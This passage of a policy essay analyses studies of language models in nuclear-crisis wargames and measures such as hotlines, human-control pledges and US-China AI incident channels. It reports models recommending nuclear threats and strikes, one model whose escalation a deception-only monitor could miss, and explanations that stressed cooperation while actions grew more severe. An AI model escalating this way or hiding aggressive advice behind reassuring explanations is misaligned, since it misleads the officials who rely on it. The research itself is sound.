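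All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. Of the four models trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear attack, and the other two did so rarely or never. A version of GPT-4 without that training chose nuclear action about 7% of the time.

Rivera and colleagues gave each action a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack, and added up the scores. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 with no violent acts, while Llama-2-Chat averaged only 4.4 despite a few nuclear attacks. This is partly because GPT-4 took about three times as many actions, and its many small steps added up to a higher score. A ministry that chose the model with the lower score would therefore have chosen the one that used nuclear weapons. The researchers also report how often each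 kind of action occurred, which is more informative here. They call the study a proof of concept.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the neutral version with a small model, Mistral-7B, to see whether ordinary users could reduce escalation. They changed the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and added short instructions to the prompt. They ran each version ten times.

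| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results show that users can easily influence escalation, at least with this model, but a user who wanted an aggressive plan could presumably change the instruction to get one. The study also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals. An adviser that always recommends restraint would be useful in a security dilemma but dangerous in a deterrence game, where a rival might exploit it.

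A later experiment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suggests that goals may matter even more. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The AI players set their own aims and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, though they held some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when Red was given the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

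The new objective changed Red's type, in the game-theoretic sense. A state that must win the disputed land has different payoffs from one that can live with the border, so the game-theoretic models would predict a change in its behaviour. The result is also a reason for caution in interpreting Payne's games and those of Rivera and colleagues, because both gave the players conflicting aims.

League and Dawson caution that they ran each version only a few times, and that their games had different goals from Payne's and no menu of moves. Other researchers blame the models' training texts, which contain much more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about restraint. To separate these explanations, League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of a single scenario with one fixed version of one model. The runs would vary in whether they set goals and whether they offered a menu or left the moves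 open.

The wording of a briefing can change how far models escalate, even when the basic situation stays the same. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models on a dispute over Greenland, and all of them escalated more when the briefing emphasised coercion. Mistral Large 3 reached the highest level of escalation with little detectable deception, so a monitor that checked only for deception could have missed the escalation.

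### Language models beside human players

Researchers can test whether AI players behave like people by giving both the same crisis. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, recruited 214 national security experts and formed them into 48 teams. The teams advised an American president about a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan, then about the aftermath of an AI weapon misfiring and killing Chinese crew members. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams facing the same choices.

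GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while the newer models matched them on fewer, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The simulated discussions were also unnaturally harmonious. When Lamparth and colleagues told the models that every team member was a strict pacifist, or that every one was an aggressive sociopath, the actions did not change significantly.

That last result is a serious problem for anyone using such players to test a theory about types, because a modeller could label one Arland peaceful and another aggressive and get the same behaviour from both. Together with the Livermore runs, it suggests that giving a model a concrete goal may change its behaviour more than describing its character does, though the two experiments used different models and games.

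The human teams didn't fit the theory perfectly either. Lamparth and colleagues told some teams that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was less accurate, and found no effect on their choices. A leader in the game-theoretic model would pay close attention to that difference. With only 48 teams, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

In a smaller game, described in Jaffer and Jones's *Artificial Instinct* (National Security Institute, 2024), a human team was more aggressive than an AI. Each played the US National Security Council during a Taiwan crisis, against people playing China. The human team raised the stakes and showed that it was willing to confront China directly, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. One game can't establish which behaviour is typical, but it is evidence against the idea that AI always escalates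 more than people.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models followed human choices at first and then diverged from them. Six models received the same briefings and menus as groups of American graduate students. The models agreed with the students on 25–54% of decisions in the first round and 16–33% in the second. Each menu had three to six options, so random choices would agree about 17–33% of the time, and by the second round the models did little better than that. But there was roughly one student group for each role, and two groups of students might not have agreed with each other either.

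The models' explanations in that study stressed cooperation, stability and reducing risk, even though their actions became more severe from the first round to the second. An official who read only the explanations could easily underestimate how severe the advice was.

### The same question asked five times

The newest large test, which Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presented on 3 December, uses single questions instead of long games. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, varied the countries and wording, and put each version to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using either.

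Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of these answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8–22%. Their advice also varied when the same question was repeated, which an official who asked only once would not have seen. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others.

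On average, the models also recommended a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, which the study can't separate from bias. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by up to eight percentage points, depending on the model.

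GPT-5.2 took part in both this test and Payne's games, where it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every game with a deadline. Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers counted. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 choices across the two players. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would contain at least one. Payne found 95%, so the goals, the rules and the pressure of a continuing contest probably mattered too.

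The single questions did not let the models consult an ally, send a private message or ask for more information. When Jensen and colleagues reran some questions with "none of the above" added, the models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation. There were no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether experts would have been more consistent.

### How many runs are enough

Rare events are the most important ones in nuclear crises, and small studies can easily miss them. If no nuclear strike occurs in a set of independent simulation runs, the number of runs determines the highest strike rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result. The figures below use the usual 95% confidence level.

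| Runs without a nuclear strike | Strike rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 3 | Up to 63% |
| 10 | Up to 26% |
| 100 | Up to 3% |
| 1,000 | Up to 0.3% |

Rivera and colleagues had ten peaceful runs for some models, which is weak evidence of safety. More runs would reduce the effect of chance, but not of bias. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a scale with a butcher's thumb on it. Weighing the same steak a hundred times gives a precise but wrong answer. To find the bias, researchers have to change the model, the wording or the rules.

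In a long game, it is difficult to tell which facts affect an AI's decisions because each move affects all the later ones. *The Prompt War* (2025) uses a simpler method, in which an AI decides whether to intervene in each of many short scenarios that differ in seven respects, such as the chance of victory and expected casualties. This method can show which facts affect the decision, but not how two states respond to each other over several turns.

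A model may also behave differently if it treats the crisis as a game, as people do. League and Dawson note that wargames encourage players to act when real leaders might wait. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real-world consequences and didn't mention a simulation, but a model could still infer one from countries named after colours. Researchers could test this by running the same crisis with several descriptions, some presenting it as a game and others as a live request for advice. If the model escalates only when the crisis is presented as a game, the result is weak evidence of how it would advise a ministry.

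A language model may also repeat history instead of responding to the situation. In League and Dawson's simulations of the Napoleonic Wars, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that repeated history in a simulated Cuban Missile Crisis might look realistic, but it would be useless for studying what could have gone differently.

### From simulated leaders to real governments

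Simulations can show that a proposed cause of escalation is sufficient in a particular game. In the Livermore runs, for example, the new objective appears to have been enough to cause nuclear use. But simulations can't show how often that cause operates among governments. Presidents fear for their families, answer to voters and argue with generals, and a simulation includes these pressures only if a researcher writes them into the prompt. Payne suggests that lack of fear might explain why the models used nuclear weapons so readily, but the games don't test this.

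There have been no nuclear wars between nuclear powers to check the results against. League and Dawson suggest comparing AI players with the equilibria of simple games, with past crises and with human players, but admit that none of these fully solves the problem. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that governments should use open-ended wargames to stress-test AI advisers, not to set policy. One of his concerns is that language models may both choose the moves and decide their effects. Rivera and colleagues' games had a version of this problem, because GPT-3.5 summarised the consequences of each day's actions for all the players.

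The findings apply more directly to governments that use these models as advisers. Payne gives this as a reason for the research in *Shall we play a game?* (2026), while noting that nobody is giving nuclear codes to ChatGPT. Suppose Borland replaces its model with one from a different company. The advice could become much more aggressive even though Borland's leaders, aims and weapons stayed the same, and Arland would have no way of knowing why Borland's behaviour had changed.

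### Whether advice changes decisions

An aggressive adviser is dangerous only if it influences people. Suppose Borland's leaders, acting alone, would mistakenly strike in 5% of harmless crises, while their AI adviser recommends a strike in 30%. If they follow its advice one time in five, and otherwise decide as before, the rate of mistaken strikes rises to 10%. If they follow it four times in five, the rate rises to 25%. In the earlier warning-system example, a peaceful Arland attacked first once the risk of a mistaken strike exceeded about 24%, so an adviser followed that often could cause a war in which Arland fires first.

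Simulations with AI players alone can estimate the 30%, but researchers need human participants to find out how often leaders would follow the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity, either alone or after a conversation with ChatGPT or another person. They preferred ChatGPT's advice to another person's, but neither changed how they divided the money. This result may not apply to leaders in a crisis, who may depend on the software for facts, whereas deciding what to do with one's own money needs no expertise.

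*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public, which is encouraging about trained officers. The study also warns that training would not help if official procedures required officers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justified.

*Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) recommends wargames in which real people face the same crisis with or without an AI adviser. This is the right comparison, but researchers would need about 430 games with the adviser and 430 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in mistaken strikes from 5% to 10%. By comparison, the 214 experts in Lamparth and colleagues' study made up only 48 teams.

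## Comparing measures that could reduce the risk

If a ministry finds that an AI tool makes war more likely, it can change how its staff use the tool or agree on rules with its rival instead of giving the tool up. Each measure below changes a particular quantity in the models, so the ministry can compare measures that otherwise have little in common.

| Measure | What it changes | Who is likely to resist, and why |
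|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | False alarm and miss rates | Commanders, because checks take time |
| Labels on AI-made intelligence | The error rate that readers assume | Analysts, because readers may trust their work less |
| Deliberate delay | Time to decide | States whose forces might not survive a first strike |
| Hotlines and incident notices | Each side's knowledge of the other's errors | Intelligence services, because a notice can expose a weakness |
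| Published test results | A rival's beliefs about the error rates | Suppliers and armed forces, because attackers can read them too |
| Pledges of human control | The cost of announcing an automated threat | Governments that want to keep the option |
| Bans on AI attacks against nuclear command systems | The gain from striking first, and the number of accidental attacks | Cyber commands, because they would lose a weapon |

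The last column is mostly inference from who would bear the cost.

### Requiring more than one alarm

Requiring two independent alarms, as in the warning-system example, reduces false alarms but increases misses. The table compares that rule with two systems that share a source and with a majority vote among three systems.

| Rule for striking | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Borland's payoff | Arland's payoff |
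|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system raises the alarm | 10% | 10% | 0.835 | 0.430 |
| Two independent systems agree | 1% | 19% | 0.858 | 0.673 |
| Two systems that share a source agree | 8% | 12% | 0.840 | 0.484 |
| At least two of three independent systems agree | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.882 | 0.624 |

In the third row, the second system repeats 80% of the first one's errors, which could happen if both relied on the same satellite images. Borland then pays for two systems and gains almost nothing. A majority vote among three systems reduces both kinds of error, but it would require three separate sources of evidence, which Borland may not have.

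A rule that both systems must agree before Borland strikes is also hardest to keep in a crisis. When one system raises the alarm and the other doesn't, the readings cancel out and Borland returns to its initial estimate. If that estimate was 10%, Borland waits. After Arland's troop movements in April it was 25%, above the 20% limit, so Borland would want to strike on a single alarm. At least one system gives a false alarm 19% of the time. Buying the second system would therefore nearly double the number of mistaken strikes, unless Borland's leaders kept to the rule despite having good reason to abandon it.

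The mistaken report about the Chinese ship supports using independent checks, since officials stopped the boarding by rechecking the intelligence. But it is only one case, and it doesn't show how many real threats such checks would miss.

### Labelling AI-made intelligence

A label can show the reader which error rate to assume, though it doesn't make a report more accurate. In the example of the ships, it could have warned the commander who put the chance of nuclear cargo at 90% when it was really 8%.

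A label may not be enough, because the Dutch civil servants treated advice from algorithms and human experts similarly, and a chatbot's errors misled even doctors with training in AI. A more useful label would list the original documents and the question the analyst asked, and show whether a person had compared the answer with those documents, so that readers know what to check.

Labelling AI-written reports can also make unlabelled reports look more reliable than they are. Suppose people write 50 of every 100 reports and AI writes the other 50, and 1% of the human reports and 5% of the AI reports are false. If analysts forget to label 20 of the AI reports, about 2.1% of the unlabelled reports are false. A commander who assumes that people wrote all the unlabelled reports would expect only 1% to be false.

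A labelling rule could also be too broad. If it covered every use of AI, including spelling corrections, nearly every Pentagon document could soon carry a label, because so many staff use GenAI.mil. Readers would then have no reason to pay attention to the labels. A narrower rule might cover only reports in which AI supplied or interpreted a fact, though analysts would sometimes disagree about which reports those were.

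### Deliberate delay

A ministry can also require its leaders to wait a fixed time after an alarm before responding. This helps if they learn something while waiting and don't lose too much if the attack is real.

In the warning-system example, half of the alarms were real, and striking at once was worth 0.25 to Borland. Suppose that a short delay would show for certain whether an alarm was real. If it was false, Borland would stay at peace, which is worth 1. If it was real, Borland would start fighting late and lose *x*. Waiting is worth 0.5 − 0.5*x*, which is better than striking at once if *x* is below 0.5. Borland would lose 2 if it were caught completely unprepared, so the delay is worthwhile if it causes less than a quarter of that loss.

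A more accurate warning system makes delay harder to justify. If the false alarm rate fell to 1%, then 91% of alarms would be real, and Borland would wait only if *x* was below 0.05. A ministry that buys more accurate software shouldn't assume it can also persuade its commanders to wait before acting on an alarm.

The Soviet practice of waiting for nuclear explosions before retaliating is the main historical evidence that a state can build delay into its procedures if it expects some of its weapons to survive. A state that doesn't expect this would probably resist any fixed delay, and a rival that learned the length of the delay would know how quickly its attack had to succeed.

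### Hotlines

A delay also gives governments time to talk. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's repeated game, two peaceful states escaped the conflict trap if each could see how the other had interpreted its actions. A *hotline*, a direct line between governments or armed forces, could give them some of that information.

Suppose a program from Arland enters one of Borland's command networks, and Borland thinks there is a 30% chance that Arland sent it deliberately. Arland calls to say that it was an accident. Arland would make the same call if it had sent the program deliberately, so Borland's estimate stays at 30%.

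The call would be more convincing if Arland also explained how to shut the program down. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Arland would do this after an accident, but only a 10% chance if it were attacking, because the explanation would let Borland end the attack. Borland's estimate of the probability of an attack then falls to about 5%. Hotlines therefore work best when the caller can offer something an attacker would want to withhold.

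The same line makes silence more alarming. If Borland expects an innocent Arland to call and no call comes, its estimate rises to 79%. But Arland's bureaucracy may be slow. If an innocent Arland had only a 30% chance of getting the call approved in time, silence should raise the estimate to just 36%. If Borland didn't know about these delays, it would badly overestimate the danger.

*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who doubts the usefulness of the existing military hotline between China and the United States. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon that Washington regarded as a spying device crossed the United States. Freeman says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have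 decided on a response, which may take days or longer.

AI makes such a delay more dangerous. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, whom Baptista and Chen also cite, warns that one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country could mistake the response for an attack. He wants a separate military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government can tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. This would give officials something to say early on, but it doesn't solve Freeman's problem, because the hotline would help only if the officer answering it had permission to talk before the leaders had met.

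### Notices about AI incidents

The United States and China took a step in this direction in September 2026. Before Xi's state visit to Washington, American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI-related national security incidents (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). After the visit, Xinhua confirmed that the two sides would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold the next round of talks in November (*China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

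Two months later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. The staffing matters because Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has led on the subject for Washington. Treasury officials may be able to arrange talks, but military commanders need the information in a crisis. China has placed AI under the arms control department of its Foreign Ministry, while Baptista and Chen note that Washington has no single equivalent.

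The governments also have to decide what counts as an incident. If they report every malfunction, a serious notice could get lost among trivial ones, as alarming reports did in the Soviet RYAN programme, but neither side will get any practice at exchanging notices if they report only disasters. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. This favours a fairly low threshold for reporting at first, at least for incidents that reveal little about secret systems.

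Notices could also weaken deterrence by giving attackers an excuse. In the example of the attack on the port, Borland deterred the culprit by punishing it 80% of the time. If an attacker could escape half of those punishments by reporting the attack as an accident, the attack would be worthwhile. Borland could reduce this danger by accepting the excuse only when the notice came quickly and helped Borland repair the damage.

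### Telling a rival how a system was tested

A rival's mistaken beliefs about a warning system can be as dangerous as the system's errors. In the earlier example, a normal Arland attacks if it overestimates Borland's false alarm rate. Borland's best possible payoff then falls from 0.835 to zero, the payoff from war.

Borland could publish its test results to correct the mistake, but an aggressive Arland might learn from them how to avoid detection. Suppose this raised the miss rate from 10% to 40%. Borland's payoff would fall to 0.775, which is a small loss compared with the war that disclosure would prevent. But if Arland already knew the true false alarm rate, Borland would take that loss without gaining anything from disclosure.

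Borland may be able to get most of the benefit with fewer drawbacks by publishing the system's false alarm rate and keeping its miss rate secret. A peaceful state mainly wants to know how often the system flags harmless acts, while an attacker wants to know which hostile acts it misses.

Arland would still have to believe the published false-alarm rate, and Borland would want it to seem low whether or not it was. One solution would be a joint test, in which Arland supplied recordings of its own past exercises, which it knows were harmless, and Borland ran them through the system with observers present. If Borland revealed only the total number of alarms, Arland would learn little about what had caused them. But Arland could cheat by submitting many recordings of one kind of exercise to find out whether the system recognised it.

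No pair of rivals is known to have run such a test, and its results would go out of date quickly. The Pentagon has a 30-day target for fielding new models, so a rival could take longer to check a system than the armed forces spent using it. Results would stay valid for longer if states left the software in their most sensitive warning systems unchanged for a fixed period, but known faults would also go unfixed for longer.

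### Requiring a human decision

Many governments promise that a person, rather than a machine, will make the most serious decisions. In the model, this affects the risk of escalation only if the person changes the error rates.

Borland could require an officer's approval before any strike that follows an alarm from its warning system. If the officer approves every strike, the false alarm and miss rates both stay at 10%. Suppose instead that she re-examines the evidence for half of the alarms and approves the rest without checking. Of the alarms she checks, she rejects 90% of the false ones and, by mistake, 10% of the real ones. The false alarm rate then falls to 5.5% and the miss rate rises to 14.5%.

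Both procedures keep a human in control, and a foreign government could hardly tell them apart. A ministry can tell which one it has if it occasionally sends its officers false alarms in exercises and records how many they reject. It would also have to include realistic simulations of genuine alarms, because an officer could pass a test with only false ones by rejecting everything.

### The US-Chinese pledge of November 2024

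When they met in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan quotes this from the White House's summary of the meeting.

The pledge covers only the final decision, not the warning systems, target lists and advisers that shape it, and it doesn't define human control. Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, would arguably have complied, because officers in a bunker made the final decision. The American "dead hand" that Lowther and McGiffin proposed might also comply, because the president would have chosen the responses beforehand.

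Britain, France and the United States had made a broader promise in 2022, in a joint paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to *informing* a decision about nuclear use, as well as to carrying it out. This covers some of the ways AI could mislead a leader. The UN General Assembly has also adopted resolutions on military AI, including one in 2025 about AI in nuclear command systems, but they don't bind states.

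By the usual definition, the Lima pledge was cheap talk when the leaders made it, because a government that secretly planned to automate its nuclear forces could have made the same statement just as easily. Cheap talk can still be useful when nobody gains by lying. Both countries would suffer if a faulty machine started a nuclear war, and neither appears to want a machine that can launch weapons by itself.

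In the model of delegated threats, the pledge might constrain a state a little. A secret launch machine can't frighten a rival, so a state that wanted to use one for coercion would have to announce it and openly break its word. In the earlier example, announcing the machine was worth 9 to Arland. The pledge would deter Arland only if breaking it meant losing more than 9 in trust and support abroad, which seems a lot to expect from a one-sentence promise.

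The pledge is less effective against a machine meant mainly to reassure a state's own leaders, as Perimeter was, because a government could build one without telling anyone.

A requirement that a person approve every launch order would be hard to verify. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but not to check whether a launch order needs a person's approval. Inspectors would need access to some of the state's most secret computers, and what they learned might help their own country disable those computers. The state could also change a setting after the inspectors left, or keep a second system elsewhere. Even if inspectors confirmed that an officer was present to approve launches, they couldn't confirm that the officer would ever refuse one.

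Partial evidence is more realistic. Each country could describe its approval procedure, let the other watch an exercise, or publish laws and military regulations that require human approval. A regulation is harder to break secretly than a leader's promise, because many officers have to know about the regulation. None of these measures would expose a small, well-hidden programme.

### What has followed

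Baptista and Chen report that in February 2026 Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the pledge an important point of agreement, but saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. This integration is compatible with the pledge, which does not restrict most such uses.

China's summary of Xi's September visit to Washington said that AI "must be kept under human control". Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent described a much broader understanding. He said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

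The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The article doesn't mention military decisions. Neither the article nor Bessent's reported remarks mention the round of AI talks due that month.

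Governments often leave things out of their summaries, so the difference doesn't prove that Bessent misreported the meeting. But for now the wider pledge rests on one American official's television interview. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. The pledge is also easier to satisfy than it sounds, because any large operation involves a human somewhere and each government can decide for itself which operations are "major".

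Lonergan treats the new dialogue and incident channel as *confidence-building measures*, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and may reduce the risk of accidental or inadvertent escalation. She argues that they are not arms control, because they include no enforcement or verification and leave the balance of AI power unchanged. Judged as confidence-building, two years of talks have achieved something, but it's too early to say whether the channel will work under pressure.

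New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's NPT review conference ended without consensus. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests there may now be more room for agreement on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear or AI issues. This is a hope behind a new research project, which has not yet identified measures that states might agree on.

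### Red lines around nuclear command systems

In September, Jiang and Melanie Sisson of Brookings made the most specific proposals so far. They took part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese perspective.

According to Baptista and Chen, Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed banning AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, with further protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wanted the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they couldn't use the same words to justify different degrees of automation.

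These rules go further than the 2024 pledge because they cover an act that might cause a decision about using nuclear weapons. An autonomous program could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country it attacked might have only minutes to work out whether the rival government had ordered the attack. If states kept to the rules, fewer such accidents would happen. If states stopped planning such attacks altogether, they would also have less to gain from striking first. However, Sisson's rule would still allow a person to order such an attack.

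The rules could make the remaining accidents more dangerous. Suppose that over some period Borland would expect ten accidental intrusions into its nuclear command system and two deliberate ones. An intrusion then has a 17% chance of being deliberate. If the rules prevent nine of the ten accidents but neither of the deliberate attacks, the chance rises to 67%. In the security dilemma, that moves Borland from below the 20% limit to far above it. The rules would still be worth having because they would cut the number of intrusions from twelve to three, but they would increase the need for a hotline that someone answers.

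Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed the proposals. Baptista and Chen report that Trump has warned broad restraints could hand China an advantage, while Beijing sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance. A narrow ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems would do little to slow either country's AI industry, so those objections apply to it less than to most AI agreements. Military secrecy is probably the bigger obstacle. To agree on which computers are off limits, each country would have to reveal something about where its nuclear command systems are, and that information would also be useful to an attacker.
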